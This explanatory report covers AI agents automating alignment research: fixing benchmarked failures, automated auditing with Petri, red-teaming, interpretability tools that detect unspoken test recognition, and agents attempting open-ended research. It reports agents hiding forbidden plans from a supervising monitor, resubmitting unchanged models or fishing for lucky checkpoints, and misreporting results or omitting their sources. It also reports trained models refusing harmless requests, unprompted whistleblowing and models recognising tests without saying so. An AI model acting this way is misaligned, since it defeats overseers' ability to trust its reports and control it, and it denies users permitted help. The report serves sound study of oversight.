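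To test whether optimising several benchmarks at once helps, the researchers had one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark held out in the main study. It would therefore have passed the held-out test despite failing on two other benchmarks for the same fault. This is a reason to use more than one held-out test per failure and to give more weight to the audits.

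Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Almost none of their gains carried over to other benchmarks, and many of their methods just made the model refuse more requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

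### What the capability check let through

Safety training can make a model less useful, so every method also had to pass a check on general ability. The evaluator gave the trained model 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that test whether it follows exact instructions. It rejected the trained model only if that model's 95% confidence interval on at least one test lay entirely below the original model's.

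That rule is lenient because, with 200 questions, each interval extends roughly six points either side of the measured score, so the two intervals can overlap even when the scores are more than ten points apart. The authors estimate that a drop generally had to exceed 11 to 13 points for the check to catch it. They write that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

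Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods. Maths scores mostly held up, but fell by 10 points for the reward hacking method and by 5 for the social bias method. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten scores fell. If training had no effect on instruction-following, that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries (somewhat more often in practice, since several runs shared a model and therefore a baseline). Training almost certainly made the models worse at following instructions. The size of the drops is also suspicious, because several winners ended up close to the limit, and agents that search for the highest score tend to use as much of the permitted drop as they can.

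Anthropic announced that Claude had found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The conclusion of the original August paper described the methods as "preserving" general capabilities, but the current version has "largely preserving". The newer wording fits the results better, though "largely" still somewhat overstates them for a model that lost a tenth of its ability to follow instructions.

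### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. They could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen's team then implemented each idea and used it to train the target model three times, with a different random seed each time.

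The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Counting ideas that failed the capability check, the highest human scores were 68% on deception, 23% on power seeking, 15% on prompt injection, 12% on sycophancy and 10% on jailbreaks. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

Anthropic's example was deception, where agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best from each side gives agents a much smaller lead, 82% to 68%. Two of the human ideas scored 51% and 68%, so the other four must have scored close to zero.

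An idea can score zero without being bad, because the geometric mean gives zero to an idea that works well on two benchmarks but slightly harms the third. An agent would see which benchmark was the problem and try again, whereas the human researchers submitted their proposals and never saw a result. The best human proposal for deception described its training settings as starting values to tune, but the researcher who wrote it had no chance to tune them.

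The agents, meanwhile, could keep the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, which also favours methods that scored well by luck. The paper acknowledges both problems and does not treat the result as a direct comparison. It presents the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The time the agents took to catch up is more informative. They needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea had passed the capability check with a score above zero. On jailbreaks, five agents took 14.5 hours to beat an idea that closed only 10% of the gap, though they later closed 67%. If the agents were much better than people at devising methods, they would have won with their first few attempts. On these four failures, the best untested human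 idea was better than the agents' early ideas, and the agents won by testing and revising.

That can still be a good reason to use the agents. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, not counting the GPUs. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on a single idea costs $1,200. The comparison would be fairer if the researchers could run experiments for a few days. That would probably narrow the gap considerably on some failures, but it would cost much more per idea tested.

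### Why human ideas did not help the agents

Chen and colleagues tested whether the human proposals were more valuable as starting points. The agents did about equally well in the 30 runs that began with a human idea and the 30 in which they chose their own.

This happened even though the human ideas were rated more surprising than the agents' ideas. A panel of Claude models scored each idea from 1 to 100 on how surprising it was, given the existing literature. The human ideas averaged 42, a random sample of the agents' ideas 33, and the agents' winning methods 36.

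A closer look at jailbreaks suggests that agents given human ideas soon converged on the approach they would have used anyway. The researchers ran three kinds of team seven times each: one without human ideas, one whose five agents shared an idea, and one in which each agent had a different idea. Agents given an idea were told to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The researchers measured the variety of methods with Shannon entropy, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. Teams with five ideas started out more varied than those with one, at 1.9 bits against 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. All three kinds of team ended up near 0.4 bits, which means that nearly every new method belonged to the same family.

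Starting directions made a large difference in the weak-to-strong experiment. They probably mattered less here because researchers have studied these ten failures for years, and the agents began each run by surveying what had worked. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. Converging on the standard approach does little harm when that approach is sound. Even the agents without human starting points drew on human ideas, because they had read the same papers. The experiment shows that people don't need to choose the agents' starting points on well-studied problems, but it doesn't show that agents could do without human research.

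The agents seem to settle too readily on similar methods. When the researchers allowed only methods that a judge rated as surprising, the best sycophancy score rose from 23% to 34%, and the power-seeking score stayed at 41%. In the audits, however, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, while the surprising method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely safer than the original model. This could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind, but it is another case in which the benchmark score did not reliably predict the audit result.

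### Training larger models, including Claude

A company needs to fix many faults in one model without causing new ones. Chen and colleagues tried this on two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, with eight GPUs per agent, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. Running dozens of benchmarks for every attempt would have been too slow, so they optimised Petri audit scores directly. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

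The ten goals conflicted with helpfulness, though rarely with one another. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 on a measure that combines how many behaviours improved and by how much. The researchers rejected it and every other attempt that scored above 21.6 for refusing too many harmless requests. The winning attempt scored 21.6 and passed the refusal check by the narrowest possible margin.

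The trial closest to a company's real work used Claude models as both researcher and target. The target was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The researcher, Claude Sonnet 5, was slightly weaker, scoring 156 to the target's 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods.

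Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one contained only about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Claude Opus 4.8.

This result is much better than the weak-to-strong experiment's result on a production model. One important difference is that Sonnet 5 searched on the production model itself, so no method had to transfer from small models. If that explains the difference in results, companies should have agents experiment on the model they want to fix, though each attempt costs more.

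The 65% comes from the same audit that the agent was optimising for. In the main study, the agents optimised benchmarks, and the audit was an independent test. In this trial, the agent saw the audit score after every attempt and kept the best of more than 50, and the paper reports no separate test of the winner. The score is good evidence that the model behaves better in the kind of conversation that Petri creates, but weaker evidence about its behaviour in other settings, such as a coding task that lasts for days.

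A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. The researchers rejected datasets that made the target appear more aware of being tested, but they could judge this only from what the model wrote, and a model could suspect a test without saying so. The audits could also miss rare behaviour. Each audit of the larger open models covered 548 conversations. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of that size would miss it about 95% of the time. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model at this stage would normally go through.

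Anthropic described the winning dataset as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production alignment procedure. That figure does not appear in the paper, which compares the 2,400 examples with two published training recipes for open models. One uses about 300,000 preference comparisons and the other over 1.4 million, or about 125 and 580 times as many. None of these ratios is a fair comparison, because the larger datasets also train models in things that the trial did not measure. The trial makes it plausible that a small, well-chosen dataset can fix much of what a given audit detects, but nobody has shown that such a dataset could replace the rest of a company's alignment training.

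### Failures without a benchmark, slow feedback and cheating

Of the paper's two titles, "Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures" is more accurate than "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures", because every result depends on somebody having built good tests beforehand. The first title limits the claim to faults that researchers have already defined and can measure, while the second suggests that agents can deal with alignment failures in general. "Reliably" has some basis, since the agents improved their scores in every run and beat the original model on every held-out test.

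Chen and colleagues discuss three ways the approach could fail. The most basic is that some model failures have no benchmark, so agents would have nothing to optimise. A fault may be new, or it may have been too minor in earlier models for anyone to write a test, and then become dangerous in a more capable one. The researchers suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will show, using past generations as examples. They also propose tools that could turn a few transcripts of a newly found failure into a full evaluation. Both ideas would automate part of the evaluation design that Anthropic identified in April as the new bottleneck.

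Slow feedback is another concern. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and could be scored soon after. Some failures may only appear when a model works on its own for days, and a researcher may need many such runs to measure them. Alignment work on those failures would continue, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities work. The paper proposes training models to forecast whether an experiment will succeed, so that agents use long runs only for the most promising ideas.

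The remaining worry is that the agents themselves cheat. After each run, a monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their private reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every case that looked suspicious and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves methods. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of a leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission of a method that was already good, and none became a winning method.

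The attempts to mislead the monitor are few but more worrying than the resubmissions, because in them an agent hides its intentions from the system that supervises it. The monitor detected them because the agents wrote down what they were doing, so the true number could be higher than 39. Anthropic is only "cautiously optimistic" that it found most of the cheating, and notes that the same might not hold for future models. An agent more determined to get a high score could hide its reasoning or tamper with the scoring.

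Chen and colleagues chose failures that have benchmarks partly to limit this danger. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on hard-to-supervise tasks, optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Benchmarks avoid the errors reviewers make when they are tired or defer to a confident argument, but they also have gaps, and agents found several in Chen and colleagues' study. The agents made models refuse harmless requests and sacrificed as much instruction-following as the check allowed. The researchers could see both problems because they had chosen to measure harmless-request refusals and instruction-following.

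## Automated auditing, red-teaming and interpretability

Chen and colleagues audited their retrained models with Petri, an existing tool. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research. AI is already a routine tool in this kind of alignment work. People decide what to look for, models do most of the testing, and people interpret the results.

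### How an automated audit works

To test by hand whether a model would use blackmail to protect its goals, a researcher would have to invent a company, write its emails, build the fake software the model will use, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate most of this work.

The researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language the situation or behaviour to explore. An auditor model makes a plan and starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and make up what those tools return. For example, if the target tries to open an inbox, the auditor writes the emails. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript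 on several scales, such as deception and sycophancy, so the researcher can find and read the worst conversations.

In the first large trial of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but the company called the evaluation "very provisional". Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others will see its results as neutral. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 seeds.

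The researchers' follow-up of one odd result was more informative than the averages. Some models, working as agents in fictional companies, came across evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task and tried to report it without asking anyone. The researchers varied the scenario one feature at a time. Models reported less when they had less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not complicit and when the wrongdoing was milder. But some tried to report companies for explicitly harmless practices, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Petri ran the conversations, but the researchers chose the comparisons that made this explanation plausible.

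### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of having an internal method that finds jailbreaks of the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological weapons misuse at least as well as hundreds of these bounty hunters combined. It expected to automate this method heavily. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The company had compared its automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

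Hundreds of people competing for rewards are a much stronger human baseline than two researchers with a week, or 28 who never saw their ideas tested. But Anthropic set the standard, ran the system and judged the result. Its criterion, whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", requires judgement as well as counting. Red-teaming also suits automation, because an attacker learns quickly whether an attempt worked. People still have to decide which information is dangerous enough to block, and how many harmless requests they are willing to block with it.

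### What an AI judge can miss

A judge model sometimes misreads a conversation. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over hundreds of transcripts, but mistakes that the judge shares with the auditor do not. If both models learned from similar text, the auditor may never test for some behaviour, and the judge may rate it as acceptable when it appears. Running more conversations makes the result more precise without correcting these mistakes. For instance, a judge biased towards stories about brave whistleblowers might approve of a model that reported the sweet factory.

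Anthropic acknowledges that using current AI systems as auditors "imposes some fundamental limits" on these tests. An AI judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. Having people grade a sample by hand and compare their grades with the judge's is safer.

Because of these blind spots, an audit that finds misbehaviour is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model lied during the audit, anyone can confirm it by reading the transcript. A clean result means little unless the auditor tested the situations where the model might misbehave and the judge recognised any misbehaviour that occurred.

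### When the target recognises a test

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass every audit it recognises. Petri is vulnerable to this because the auditor invents the target's surroundings, including emails and software, which often look artificial. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that giving the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised the rate at which audits for reward hacking were mistaken for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%.

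The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps these models cheat about as often whether or not they recognise a test. But most of the audits still looked artificial, so the experiment can't rule out that a fully convincing one would reveal more.

To detect suspicion that the target never puts into writing, researchers have to examine its internal activity.

### Describing a model's activity in words

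As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. They have used AI to help since at least 2023, when OpenAI used one language model to describe the individual neurons of another. EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* did the same for features, which are patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. A single model can have millions of features, far too many for people to describe by hand. *LatentQA* trained a model to answer questions about activations. This kind of training requires examples with known answers.

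Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without known answers. They make two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. A description that leaves out something important makes this harder, so training the first copy to help the second should produce more informative descriptions. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

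FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

The score is 0 if the second copy always predicts the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation perfectly. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction does not prove that the description is true, because the two copies could have developed a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

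They also tested whether a description captured something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the second copy turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This kind of steering worked only about half the time.

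The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false claims, and further training did not reduce the number. Some descriptions quote phrases that appear nowhere in the text. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur across neighbouring words. Unlike claims about the text, claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked by reading the text, so the researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them by other means.

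For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt contained any plausible clue. From this, the researchers themselves guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

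The descriptions also revealed signs of unspoken test recognition. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found these signs in 16% of cases on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned suspecting a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. These numbers are better for comparing tests than for measuring how often a model recognises one. On a blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged, partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each long response. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness, or left it unchanged, on all eleven evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited. If the method were detecting only noise, measured awareness would probably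 have risen on some of them.

### Agents that search for a planted flaw

Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real model, so it is impossible to say how much an audit missed. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and test whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds only if it discovers that the model has learned about the biases and is exploiting them, which takes more than listing the model's odd habits.

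The auditing agents that Bricken and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2025 could find a model's flaw with the help of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model. They failed when the autoencoder was trained without the invented documents that had caused the flaw. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly by helping the agents search for text that revealed the flaw, which would be little use when no particular document caused it.

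Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar task to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, some of which had a description tool trained only on generic text. Each agent questioned the target, inspected its activity, tested hypotheses and submitted a report. A typical successful agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate and then found descriptions that linked it to known reward-model biases. When agents had no access to the training data, those with the tool won 12% to 15% of the time and those without the tool won less than 3%. The tool helped agents connect an odd habit to the motive behind it, but it did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

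The invented study was in the pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first. Agents with access to the data from every training stage mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that misalignment starts there. Agents with only the pretraining data did better, often finding the study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". A person could have prevented the misdirected searches by assigning different agents to different stages, much as assigned directions kept the weak-to-strong agents from all trying the same thing.

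A success rate of 12% could still be useful if agents are cheap to run. If the runs were independent, ten of them would produce at least one correct report 72% of the time. But about nine of the ten reports would be wrong, and a real audit has no answer key, so people or some further test would have to identify the correct one.

The test was also easier than a real audit because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations from a layer of the network where earlier research had found signs of reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models, though they did mention some of the individual biases. An auditor who did not know the flaw would not know which layer to choose. The same agents would probably do worse than 12% to 15% on an unknown flaw that was equally well hidden, though stronger agents might do better.

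People had to decide what counted as finding the flaw, even though it had been planted. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric based on a 2025 rubric that had given too little credit to agents whose evidence came from the model's internal activity. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the new rubric until Claude's grades agreed with theirs.

### Anthropic's interpretability priorities in December 2026

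In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

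The change is partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also says investigators need to know why AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift toward practical work a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

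Compute also limits the text-based tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. An agent that works for hours can easily produce more than that, so someone has to choose which parts to examine.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic about the older aim. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, started the 2023 OpenAI project, which could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons (counting each one's two directions of activity separately) have one main function and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

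Better tools explain some of the difference. One neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions, because the tool showed only the preceding text, and often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Even if the percentages are right, a list of what each neuron does would not show whether a model will lie in a situation nobody has tried. But it would give agents a huge number of small, well-defined things to study, so this older programme may be easier to automate than the shift in priorities suggests.

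### From fixing known faults to finding unknown ones

These tools have already helped with models that companies release, whereas the weak-to-strong method did not help when Anthropic tried it on one. But the planted-flaw test suggests that agents are much worse at finding a model's flaws than at fixing a fault that someone has already defined. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the weak-to-strong agents got a score after every attempt, while an auditing agent submits one report and gets no feedback until the end. However, real auditors also work without a score, so the test result is some of the most direct evidence so far against assuming that success on scored problems carries over to unscored ones.

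The August study rejected datasets that made the target model write more about being tested, but the work on unspoken test recognition also weakens this safeguard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs of test recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model had written nothing about being tested. A dataset could therefore have made the target better at recognising audits without anyone noticing. Comparing the target's internal activity before and after training would be a sensible extra check.

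*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes automating more of the work that people still do. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, wants to build an assistant that could turn a question, such as whether a model has an objective it would not admit to, into a testable criterion and produce data that meets that criterion. The plan includes training the assistant on many oversight tasks with verified answers. Planted flaws could supply some of those tasks and give auditing agents the kind of score they currently lack. The agents would then become good at finding flaws that people know how to plant, but researchers would still need evidence that they can also find flaws nobody has thought of.

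## How AI agents do on open-ended research

The agents that beat human researchers on scored alignment problems could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Researchers rarely get feedback like that. They have to decide what to try, judge what a result means and recognise when a project is going nowhere. When several groups tested agents on such work in 2026, the models were strong at most of the engineering. The best models also chose and interpreted experiments well when they had a clear number to improve, but no model produced much that was new.

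### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted an alternative to automatically scored benchmarks and to conference decisions on AI-written papers. Conference decisions are unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, and each time they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also easily generate dozens of papers with AI, submit them all, and mention only the one that got in.

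The researchers instead use shadow evaluations. They find a good paper that is not yet public, give an agent its central question, and have the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't have memorised the answer and can't look it up, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, which is close to alignment research, concerns the personas a language model can take on, including how far people can control them. The other concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. For that paper, the agent had to design a detector for changes in the character of the incoming data, which may make the model's predictions unreliable.

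Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs and full access to the web. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The researchers gave no hints about promising directions and stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable draft.

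Both papers were rejected. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got 2 and the tables paper got 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no internal signal would work. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre". He had predicted in March that AI would soon take over nearly all well-specified technical work.

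The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but only one error, the bug in OpenClaw, needed a human. The agents were also fairly honest. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the lead agents caught all five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported a result.

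The agents also had enough ideas at the start. Both reviewers thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and the personas paper got its best mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. The paper included one small result that interested the reviewers. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

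### How the agents spent six days

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures. The most damaging was poor judgement about what good research requires. The agents tested ideas on small datasets they picked by hand or generated, and took a failure there as proof that the idea was wrong. Because they began with their most ambitious idea, they discarded the best ideas first. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration of three methods, but stopped after five hours because the first method had shown some basic promise.

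The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The AI reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

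A third failure was that the agents never started over. The tables agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent its remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. It could have handed the question to a fresh subagent with no information about the failed attempts, but agents rarely did this. The test may have contributed, since the agent had to submit a paper and could not just report that it had failed.

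The other two failures were a poor sense of time and money and a tendency to forget instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To check that OpenClaw was not to blame, the researchers repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

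Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions. No human attempted either question in six days, so a human team might also have failed. The logs are therefore better evidence than the grades. A competent researcher with 100 hours left and a weak result would have tried something else, whatever grade the paper got.

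If AI reviewers could judge research reliably, developers could score some open-ended research and use the reviewers' verdicts to train agents. Both papers in this study were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have judged them correctly. The reviews are promising because they identified so many real problems, but they don't show whether the reviewers can recognize good research.

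### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test that falls between open-ended and scored research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to come up with a new method themselves, but its performance was scored numerically. The task was to improve post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text. The agents' methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human paper in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

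GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing baseline, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and counting only the changes the task allowed, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

SDPO is hard to match because it is a method that worked. Many human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to match it, so the test doesn't show that the agents are worse than a typical researcher, only that they can't yet produce a publishable advance on demand. Fable 5's result may also understate its abilities. Kirgis and colleagues report that they could not test the model because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and those limits may have affected this test too.

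When the agents got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs to try to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described in detail new mechanisms that did very little, and barely mentioned the earlier work they drew on. Anyone who relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

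The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest, perhaps because they had no number to inflate. But some of Kirgis's co-authors argue that settling early on a negative result is similar to reward hacking, since it is an easy way to finish a paper.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They did better than the older models, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

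A higher score on this test can come from better memory, better engineering or better ideas, and we can't separate these for these two models. The clearest lesson is about engineering. No model matched the original result, even when it had memorised the paper or could read it. Agents evidently still struggle to get the full benefit from a known method, even though they ran experiments smoothly for Kirgis and colleagues.

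### Choosing experiments and reading noisy results

Other tests make it easier to compare models. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, reports 153 runs by 18 models on a speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The small model has 124 million parameters, and a run succeeds if its prediction error on new text falls below 3.28. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps and had no internet access to look up the human record of 2,600. Their score is the share of that 690-step gap they closed.

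Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closes 82% of the gap. Here are the best runs of six of the models:

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
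| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Prime Intellect ran the most promising attempts for longer, so the final column of scores exaggerates some differences. Two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps, or about eight percentage points, after a day. The 24-hour difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is within that range, but the differences between those two and Opus 4.8, and between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are larger. Models were improving quickly at this kind of work, and newer Claude models had already clearly overtaken the one Kirgis and colleagues used for their main test.

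Nearly all the models had the same winning ideas, but the stronger models ran better experiments. Each training run has a random starting point, so a small improvement can easily be luck. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one disappointing run, or treated a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and did a full set of eight runs only when success was likely enough to justify it.

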